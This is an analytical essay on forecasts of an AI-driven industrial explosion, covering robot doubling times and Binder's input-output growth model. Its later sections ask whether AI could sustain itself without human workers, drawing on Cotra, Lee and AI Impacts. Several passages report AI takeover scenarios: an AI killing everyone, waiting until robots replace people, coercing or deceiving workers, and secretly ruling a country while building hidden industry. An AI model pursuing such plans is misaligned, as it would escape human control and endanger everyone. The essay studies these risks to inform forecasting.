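Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar present as a rough research note, describes how an industrial explosion might unfold. They expect it to begin with AI systems directing human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system could watch and advise them as they worked. AI systems could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. None of this needs better robots, so it could start early.

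They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The manual workforce might double as AI took over office jobs and office workers moved to manual work. Multiplying 2 by 3 by 2 gives 12, which they round to 10.

That estimate looks too high. A well-run firm probably already gets more out of its workers, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the improvement twice. In countries where most people already do manual work, there aren't enough office workers to double the manual workforce. Ten times as many cars would need ten times as much steel and electricity, so mines and power stations would have to produce more too. People would also still be doing all the manual work, and they could stop working.

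In the next stage, robots take over more and more of this work until they can do all of it, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar picture a network of factories in which some machines make parts for others, so that the network as a whole can reproduce even though no single robot would copy itself. Many of its machines would be actuators that look nothing like people, such as robot arms, valves and driverless diggers. The pace of this stage depends on the robot doubling time, which is how long an automated industry takes to double its stock of robots and other actuators. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would start at about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, which is growth of about 12% a year.

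The last stage relies on very small machines. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, and bacteria multiply faster than large animals. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines, so they look at animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. But flies and rats eat complicated molecules that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start from rock, air and sunlight. The animals' growth rates also don't show whether anyone could build tiny machines that do general manufacturing.

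### Two routes to one year

Davidson and Hadshar reach their initial figure of one year in two ways. The simpler one compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value that the factory adds in a year:

years to double ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year

(Their summary table prints this fraction upside down, but their worked examples use it this way.) They cite the US Bureau of Economic Analysis for manufacturing's value added of "$2.6bn" in 2022 and its capital of "$5.4bn". Both figures must be in trillions. The US economy produced more than $25 trillion that year, and manufacturing makes up roughly a tenth of it. A later tally of the bureau's data in *AI Industrial Takeoff* puts all private buildings and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because both figures are wrong by the same factor:

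5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Strictly, this is how long the equipment takes to pay for an equal amount of new equipment. If new machines start work immediately and help build the next ones, growth compounds and the stock doubles in about 1.4 years, ignoring wear.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would slow growth a little. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but they think running factories day and night would more than offset this. Skilled AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

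The main weakness of this method is that it covers only factories. Value added excludes the materials and energy that a factory buys, so the $5.4 trillion doesn't include the mines and power stations that supply them, which would also have to double.

Their other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

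They don't trust this figure either, because a factory serves for many years and the price of a robot today covers only a small share of its cost. If factories had to double every year, the price of each robot would have to cover perhaps ten times as much of that cost. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human planning and design brings it back to about one year.

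This method also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. Their main text estimates an initial doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix concludes that it is "a few years, rather than months or decades". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

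### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

By Davidson and Hadshar's count, the world had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. Reaching 100 million means multiplying that by 1,000, which takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year.

Growth could speed up along the way, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. If a robot becomes half as costly to produce, the same factories can make twice as many. From the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled, with three as the figure for the economy as a whole. In that case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the tenth takes six weeks:

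3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125 ≈ 5.4 years

The total depends heavily on both assumptions:

| When the pace of growth doubles | Years to 100 million if the first doubling takes one year | Years if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 20 |
| After every five doublings | 7.5 | 15 |
| After every three doublings | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| After every doubling | 2.0 | 4.0 |

At the recent pace of six years per doubling, it would take 60 years.

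If the rule of three doublings held forever, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something must eventually stop the speedup. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a single kind of equipment that didn't get cheaper could hold back all the rest.

The materials for the robots themselves may be a smaller problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a billion humanoid robots a year would be about ten times the number of cars the world makes, but a car is about ten times as heavy as a robot, so the two industries would use a similar weight of material.

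Another objection to the speedup is that new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years. But Davidson and Hadshar take their figure of three doublings from the same work by Bloom and colleagues, so their estimate already allows for some of this difficulty. The objection also doesn't apply to the first doubling, which requires no new ideas.

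### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate that covers mines and power stations as well as factories. Binder, a physicist by training, works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and that robots it controls can do the physical work, but that no other technology improves.

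He relies on input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. These tables record what every industry buys from every other industry. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, list the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017.

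The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. In the form Binder uses, the condition is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output, and *g* is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, *A* gives the materials and services each industry uses up, *D* gives the goods that replace its worn-out equipment, and *K* gives the equipment it must own. If output grows at rate *g*, equipment must grow at the same rate, which takes *gKx* worth of new goods a year. In an economy where every industry depends on the others, only one mix of industries satisfies the equation with every output above zero, and the *g* for that mix is the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

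For example, suppose an economy makes only one product, and machines worth $100 produce $120 worth of it a year. Of that, $50 is used as materials and $10 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $60 can become new machines, so the economy grows at 60% a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years. If people consumed $50 of that $60, only $10 would be left for growth, and doubling would take about seven years. This is largely why Binder's economy grows so much faster than today's. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out, since there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

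Using tables for 402 industries, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The working is in a series of online posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 398 industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and can replace a worker paid $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. The posts report growth rates, which give these doubling times in years:

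| Each row adds to the ones above | Machines run as much as now | Wartime staffing, day and night | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Even with the delays, the economy doubles in well under two years, but the last row shows that the doubling time depends heavily on how much people choose to consume. The article estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double in 20 months. Binder thinks competition between companies and countries would push reinvestment above half, because whoever consumed more would soon fall behind.

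The article also claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't slow growth significantly, but the posts don't quite support this. If machines run as much as they do now, the doubling time would lengthen from 1.2 years to 2.1 if robot bodies cost ten times as much and ten times as much computing were needed. Growth would still be fast by any historical standard, but the slowdown is large, and how much computing it takes to replace a worker is very uncertain.

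In other ways the estimate may be too cautious, because it keeps the production methods of 2017, which companies designed around expensive human workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers what would happen if manufacturers changed their methods to suit cheap labour. They could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and sometimes return to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. An engineer commenting on the post reached about five weeks by also shrinking the machines to a fifth of their size, since many industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale. Binder warns that several of his adjustments are rough, and the engineer describes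 his own analysis as much cruder.

### Starting from today's economy

A doubling time of one year applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no country has. By Binder's figures, construction would have to rise from 4.7% of American output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how quickly the United States could make this change without lowering anyone's standard of living.

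Energy grows slowest of the most important industries because it's already a large part of the economy and power stations take a lot of equipment to build. Energy output doubles in about four years and again in about two more. With factories running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. This is faster than doubling once a year for ten years, because existing factories can switch to making robots. As a check, Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

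People would easily notice the changes during these years. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive, and more people might work in factories than before.

His model assumes an ideal planner who knows where every machine should go. Real investors would make mistakes, and some parts might be impossible to get at any price for a while. In the discussion under *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a copy of the first post, one reader argued that advanced computer chip production would be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build extra chip factories early to make up for the long wait. He admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The reader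 has a good point, because input-output tables measure how much things cost, and a part that costs little can still hold up everything that depends on it.

### Robots in 2026

Robots are still far from able to run an economy. Binder, writing in August 2026, reports that AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can run robot arms and fly drones. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for a price of $20,000 for its full-size model, Optimus. But Binder says production of the kind of robots needed for the economy he describes is near zero.

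The earlier count of almost 100,000 humanoids overstates the starting point. To reach it, Davidson and Hadshar added together about 27,000 of SoftBank's Pepper robots, 19,000 of its smaller Nao robots and 53,000 social and companion robots shipped in 2022. These machines talk to people and keep them company, but they couldn't build a factory.

IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots day and night since 2001. This hasn't caused an industrial explosion. Automating final assembly isn't enough to cause one if people still have to mine the metal, make the motors and chips, and build the next plant.

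Binder argues that control has held robots back more than hardware has. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an AI system with the same skill could do it too. Remote control is therefore good evidence that existing hardware can do many jobs, but weaker evidence about cost and speed, because, as Binder says, it was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present.

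It is harder to say whether AI will get that skill soon after it masters office work. Binder expects it to, because he thinks doing every remote job would already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. Davidson and Hadshar expect a delay, since physical tasks are more varied and it's expensive to record how people do them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) explores a much longer delay. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking things up, are often harder for machines than difficult calculations. In the paper's example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92.

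The 80-year gap follows from the example's assumptions that physical work requires ten million times as much computing power and that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be about 23 years. The example shows how a long delay could arise, but it gives no reason to expect one of that length.

### The dispute with economists

Many economists expect AI to have far smaller effects. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to "weak links", tasks that hold back production no matter how much other tasks improve. His example is a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose results suggest that output would be about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

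Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can move to the tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

The weak-links argument relies on the same arithmetic, as does the limit on how far AI could speed up drug development. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how much of the work will still need people, and for how long. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, but if people still had to do one task in five, growth would stop after just over two. Binder's reply also works only if displaced workers can do the remaining jobs. If the last task in twenty is repairing the machines that make computer chips, a laid-off accountant couldn't help much for several years.

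In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, the economist Matt Clancy observes that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. Electricity and computers changed nearly every industry while growth stayed modest, but they still needed people to work alongside them, and Binder's argument is about a technology that doesn't. Binder raises a similar objection to a well-known estimate that AI will add about 1% to American output over a decade, which he says essentially assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023.

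Economic theory doesn't rule out explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data and the data make further automation possible. This economy can reach full automation and unlimited output within a finite time, but only if it can keep accumulating capital. Unlimited output is impossible in the real world, so the result is a better guide to the direction of growth than to its size. Any model also requires economists to assume how well machines can replace people, which they can't determine from the history of earlier technologies.

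Binder says that current AI systems aren't close to doing everything people can do, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. His calculation shows what would follow if such systems existed, but it can't show whether or when they will exist.

### Energy

*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats oil as the one natural resource that would run short quickly. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate.

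Clean power would slow growth without stopping it. Binder calculates that an economy with factories running day and night would double in about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, compared with 0.9 with fossil fuels at today's costs. The solar figure assumes batteries that last four hours. A reader objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the real doubling time would be longer. His article puts the doubling time for an economy that runs on clean power at today's costs closer to two years than one.

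Metals matter less in his calculations. Extracting copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, but mining makes up only about 1% of output, and manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in many electrical uses.

### Whether people would allow it

Governments could forbid automated factories or limit how fast they spread. Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but thinks stopping one would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in another, and if the United States refused the technology, China could gain a much larger industrial base. If both countries refused it, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing it.

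His claim that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere" is too strong for the early years. Such an economy would need advanced chips, which very few factories can make, so a handful of governments acting together could probably delay it for a long time. Maintaining their agreement for decades would be much harder, because the reward for breaking it would grow as the technology improved.

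Some readers of Binder's posts asked who would buy so many goods. In an ordinary economy, companies stop expanding when customers have enough. But governments in an arms race might keep ordering more, and AI systems that used factories for their own purposes wouldn't need customers.

Much of the pressure to go ahead is military. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Binder expects such an economy to outproduce any rival in weapons, from artillery shells to drones. Davidson and Hadshar add that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

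Building an automated industry isn't a takeover if people still control it. AI systems could try to build their own in secret, but they'd start from very little. Growing from 1,000 robots to 100 million takes almost 17 doublings, or nearly 17 years at one doubling a year, and satellites could spot the mines and power stations long before then. They would get there much faster by taking control of an industry that people had built and already trusted AI to run.

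## Whether AI systems could do without human workers

AI systems that seized an automated industry would still depend on people for any work its machines couldn't do. People now do part of the work at every stage of making and running AI, from mining raw materials and making chips to operating power stations and replacing failed servers. If everyone died tomorrow, the computers would soon stop. Forecasters disagree by decades about when machines could do all of this work.

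### The work that keeps AI running

Electricity is the most urgent need, because a computer stops when it loses power. People run the power stations that supply the grid, as AI Impacts points out, and the grid has many parts that can break. Someone has to make and install the replacements. In an essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

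The chips in a data centre wear out more slowly. AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI calculations, lasts about five to seven years. A data centre with equal numbers of chips of every age up to six years would lose half of them within three years if nobody replaced them. Most AI chips are fairly new because the industry is growing quickly, so the decline would start more slowly. Companies also replace working chips when better ones come out, so an AI system with no other choice could probably keep some old chips running for longer.

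AI Impacts describes the supply chain for new chips as one of the most complicated ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are scattered around the world. Much of what their engineers know comes from apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

To replace human workers in the AI supply chain, robots would have to dig very pure quartz out of specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, according to *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026). They would also have to construct buildings for the finished chips and new power stations to run them. All of these machines need parts and materials from other industries, so it is hard to say where the AI supply chain ends and the rest of the economy begins.

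### The argument that AI would doom itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts' reply, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI), argues that both sides can lose such a conflict. If everybody died while the economy was anything like today's, the AI that killed them would lose its electricity and, eventually, its chips.

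Even a very intelligent system couldn't be confident that it could do the missing jobs until it had tried them. If it planned to work them out later, it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Good robot hands wouldn't remove the risk, because most people have good hands and still can't make a computer chip. The system could practise first, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also try to persuade or enslave the workers who have the skills, but it would need all the relevant people, in many countries, which is much harder than winning over a few people of its choice.

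An AI system that depended on human workers might still kill everyone if it didn't care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that people usually expect AI to seek power because they assume it has long-term goals, and it would need to survive to pursue them. Without such goals, it would have less reason to kill everyone. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might do so anyway, since some people commit murder-suicide.

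One reader of the post objected that any system able to kill everyone in an instant would be competent enough to have secured its independence already. This doesn't follow directly, since designing a pathogen and maintaining a lithography machine are very different skills. A system that planned well would at least foresee that it would still need people, but this dependence wouldn't deter a system that failed to understand it. Another reader imagined such a system, which hacks or talks its way into control of computers and power supplies, causes a disaster, and later calls for maintenance when nobody is left to provide it.

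On this argument, an AI's need for human workers protects against takeover only until machines can do their work, so a far-sighted AI has a strong reason to wait. AI Impacts does not estimate when machines will be able to do that work.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone for when AI systems could do without human workers, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. She defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, robots and industry that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

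Just to keep running, AI systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything they run on. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but once those improvements ran out, they would need more chips and power. Cotra adds that growing by many orders of magnitude would require them to make new scientific discoveries, find new materials and energy sources, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

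Cotra's test requires more than an AI population would need to outlive humanity. A thousand copies of an AI that kept a few solar farms and a small, primitive chip factory running for centuries, but never grew, would fail the test even though they had survived our extinction. So AI could become able to survive killing everyone before it was self-sufficient in her sense.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. Even AI systems capable of running power stations might not be able to build the necessary robots in time if everyone died while people were still running the stations. Cotra doubts that this gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last long. She expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to hold back adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because the industry likes new technology, isn't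 highly regulated and already tries to automate its own research. Those reasons fit AI companies and chip designers better than mines and electricity grids, which governments regulate closely. She answers that AI companies could take over the work of slower parts of the supply chain.

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she forecast a 2.5% chance of one existing by the end of 2026. That would probably require AI to surpass the best human experts in every field during the year, then quickly find a way to run all the necessary industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that manufacturers were producing, or with other machines already in use.

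### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

It would be hard to tell from outside whether an AI population was self-sufficient. Robots might do most of the work while people did odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody would know how replaceable those people were. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests testing any sector of the economy by taking all the people away and seeing what happens to output.

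Without human workers, output in every major sector today would fall by 100%. In farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand still and there would be no harvest. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector when removing the people would no longer stop production completely. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would do more harm to output than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner can now only get in a computer's way. Here is an invented example, for a sector that produces 100 units with people and AI together:

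| Level | Output without the people | Output without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below adequacy | 0 | 10 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 10 |
| Parity | 60 | 40 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

AI could survive even if the loss of all human workers cut production to 5% of its earlier level. The number of chips an industry can keep in service is roughly its yearly output multiplied by the number of years a chip lasts. If factories made a million chips a year and each lasted six years, they could sustain six million. At 50,000 a year, they could still sustain 300,000. The AI population would shrink to a twentieth of its size but survive, as long as the supply of power and spare parts fell no further than the supply of chips.

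Cotra applies the test to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chip factories, power stations and their suppliers. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in research, though she expects that if a company replaced all its researchers with today's AI agents, its progress would stop within weeks. She expects parity in research a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy perhaps a year after that. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

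She writes that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. Much of the disagreement about her forecast is over the earlier step from AI systems that do brilliant research to working mines and factories.

### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems could do without human workers. Cotra repeats her forecast that this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening.

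Lee bases his view partly on reporting about robots. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although as far as he knows they needed no hardware breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo's self-driving taxis now work, but he expects the company to need years more to build enough of them and get permission to run them. He thinks humanoid robots would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to the hundred million or billion machines that could replace people.

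Cotra asks what would follow if everyone agreed that a robot was good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts. They disagree about whether it has started, because they disagree about what is wrong with the robots companies already sell.

#### Hands

Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoid robots' bodies are already good enough and that they mainly lack good enough AI. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly. Lee thinks the bodies fall short too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't train AI on the sensations behind human dexterity because they don't have sensors that could record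 them. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the limits of cameras.

People already do some skilled work through remote-controlled machines, which supports Cotra's view. But few companies pay people in poorer countries to operate robots in richer ones. This suggests that the robots' bodies are a large part of the problem, although cost and connection delays may partly explain why the practice is rare.

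Better hands would also be harder to produce in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that the scarcest parts of a humanoid are its high-precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators, and if other makers copied this design, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière doubt that this would stop makers from meeting early demand, because warehouses and light manufacturing don't need fully dexterous hands, and better software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. But a self-sufficient AI population would also have to do the fiddly jobs that early customers can leave to people.

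#### Repairs

Lee thinks the cost of repairs matters at least as much as robot hands. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals by itself. No company would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn down.

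A world without people would have different economics. If every robot broke down once a week and each repair took a day of another robot's work, about one robot in seven would spend its time on repairs. That would be wasteful, but the rest could still run the mines. If each repair took a week of work, the robots would spend all their time repairing each other. Lee himself says that AI could tolerate weekly breakdowns if it needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, because it could constantly repair or replace them.

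AI systems could in principle be self-sufficient even if robots are unreliable. But unreliability makes companies less likely to install robots throughout the economy beforehand, and Cotra's forecast depends on their doing so.

#### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that workers gain through practice, may be the hardest thing to replace in chip making. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after particular machines and know which settings prevent which faults.

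Cotra replies that companies will train AI on what these workers know, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee is not sure that replacing the remaining workers in chip factories would be very profitable. He assumes that chip makers have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing them might save wages without making a factory much faster. Cotra points to the profit in building more factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, but a shortage of trained people makes it harder to build factories elsewhere. Lee agrees that new factories would be profitable and suggests that the main obstacle may be the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge. If he is right,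 companies have a good reason to capture that knowledge in AI.

Collier notes that the incentive is weaker for the thousands of minor suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do their work. Language models learned to write essays, write code and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She thinks robots could learn physical skills in the same way.

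If people were gone, AI would have to restart chip production by trial and error before its existing chips wore out. Lee suggests that restarting production might take people decades, and by AI Impacts' figure the chips would not last that long. AI would therefore have to recover the lost skills several times faster than people could. This is quite possible if the systems had already learned much of the work while people were alive, but very unlikely otherwise.

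#### The last few per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. For most tasks, a cheap specialised machine already does most of the work and someone only has to carry a box of parts to it, so buying a humanoid robot makes little sense. Other jobs, such as climbing telephone poles or pulling cables through crawl spaces, are scattered across the world. If AI needs material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

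Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. If the true number were 30 million, and the AI population stayed the same size, automation would reduce it like this:

| Share of the human work automated | People still needed |
|---|---|
| None of it | 30 million |
| 90% | 3 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Even 99% automation would leave AI dependent on as many people as live in a fair-sized city. Waymo's self-driving software reached a similar level ten years ago, when it handled about 99% of situations correctly, but Lee says it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

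### Why thousands would be different from millions

Cotra would also like forecasts of weaker milestones than complete self-sufficiency. She asks Lee about an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever the AI told them. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people accepted it. But he thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with present methods, just assembling ten million humanoid robots a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers.

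The number of human workers AI still needed would determine how much cooperation a takeover required. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would need food, housing, transport and some reason to go on working, and they could strike or sabotage the machines. An AI that relied on them would have to keep a large part of the human economy going. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. A group that small could also be easier to guard and hide, but only if its members worked close together, and Lee's example of the Chilean mine gives some reason to doubt that they would.

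### Restarting from salvage

AI systems might survive without a working economy if they could rebuild one from what people left behind. One version of this argument comes from an online exchange about what would happen if everyone on Earth died at once. In this scenario, one AI as clever as John von Neumann remains, running on a chip connected to a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots could salvage more chips and solar panels to run more AIs, and build more robots from spare parts.

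The sceptic had predicted that the power supply would fail within weeks or months, but the AI in this story doesn't use the grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could probably rig one to run off-grid with car batteries and ordinary wiring, so the AI should be able to do it too. The sceptic then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, although slowly and painfully.

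That concession seems too generous. The story starts with two robots that can do skilled repairs and build more robots, which is much of what Lee says engineers don't know how to make. It also assumes that a human-level AI fits on one chip, while the strongest current systems run on many linked chips in data centres. Growing from only two robots to a million takes about 19 doublings, so they would have to double about every four months to do it within six years. Growing from the roughly 16,000 humanoids that manufacturers made in 2025, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, would take only six doublings, but most of those machines can't do much useful work yet.

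Salvaged equipment would also run out. Unused chips in warehouses might last much longer than chips in constant use, but at some point the AI would have to make its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a plan for an industry on the Moon that would build itself up over six generations of equipment. It would make solar cells in the first generation, but not all its own electronics until the sixth. Rebuilding on Earth should be easier, because the Moon has no abandoned factories to learn from. The order is still relevant, because the argument for salvage explains convincingly how an AI would get power but is vague about how it would get chips.

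One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that AI might find a much simpler way to make hardware it can run on. Cotra takes seriously a more radical version, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. AI might then never need humanoid robots or today's chip factories. She thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out but thinks it might take decades. He says that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird.

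### Self-sufficiency now and self-sufficiency later

AI systems don't have to be self-sufficient when they take control. Cotra says only that they would need to be before killing the last person, and she finds it plausible that they could take and firmly hold control of the world while people still did essential physical work. AI systems could also coerce or deceive people into building what the systems lacked. One reader of the AI Impacts post expected that the quickest and cheapest route to independence would involve keeping some people around, perhaps for several generations.

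No AI can run a mine today. This is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could wipe out humanity next year and survive, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take over. It also bears on whether a takeover would last. An AI that needed millions of workers wouldn't be prepotent in Critch and Krueger's sense, because a universal strike could stop it, but each job that machines learned to do would make a strike less effective.

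An AI might instead try to build its own industry before people noticed. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would see ordinary factories and robots and attack them before they were finished. It suggests that an AI could secretly rule one country through human figureheads and have robots build more robots there, partly underground. The essay says this might take around a year, with chip factories the main difficulty, but also that the hidden industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. A year looks far too short for that, even if automated industry grew as fast as optimistic estimates suggest.

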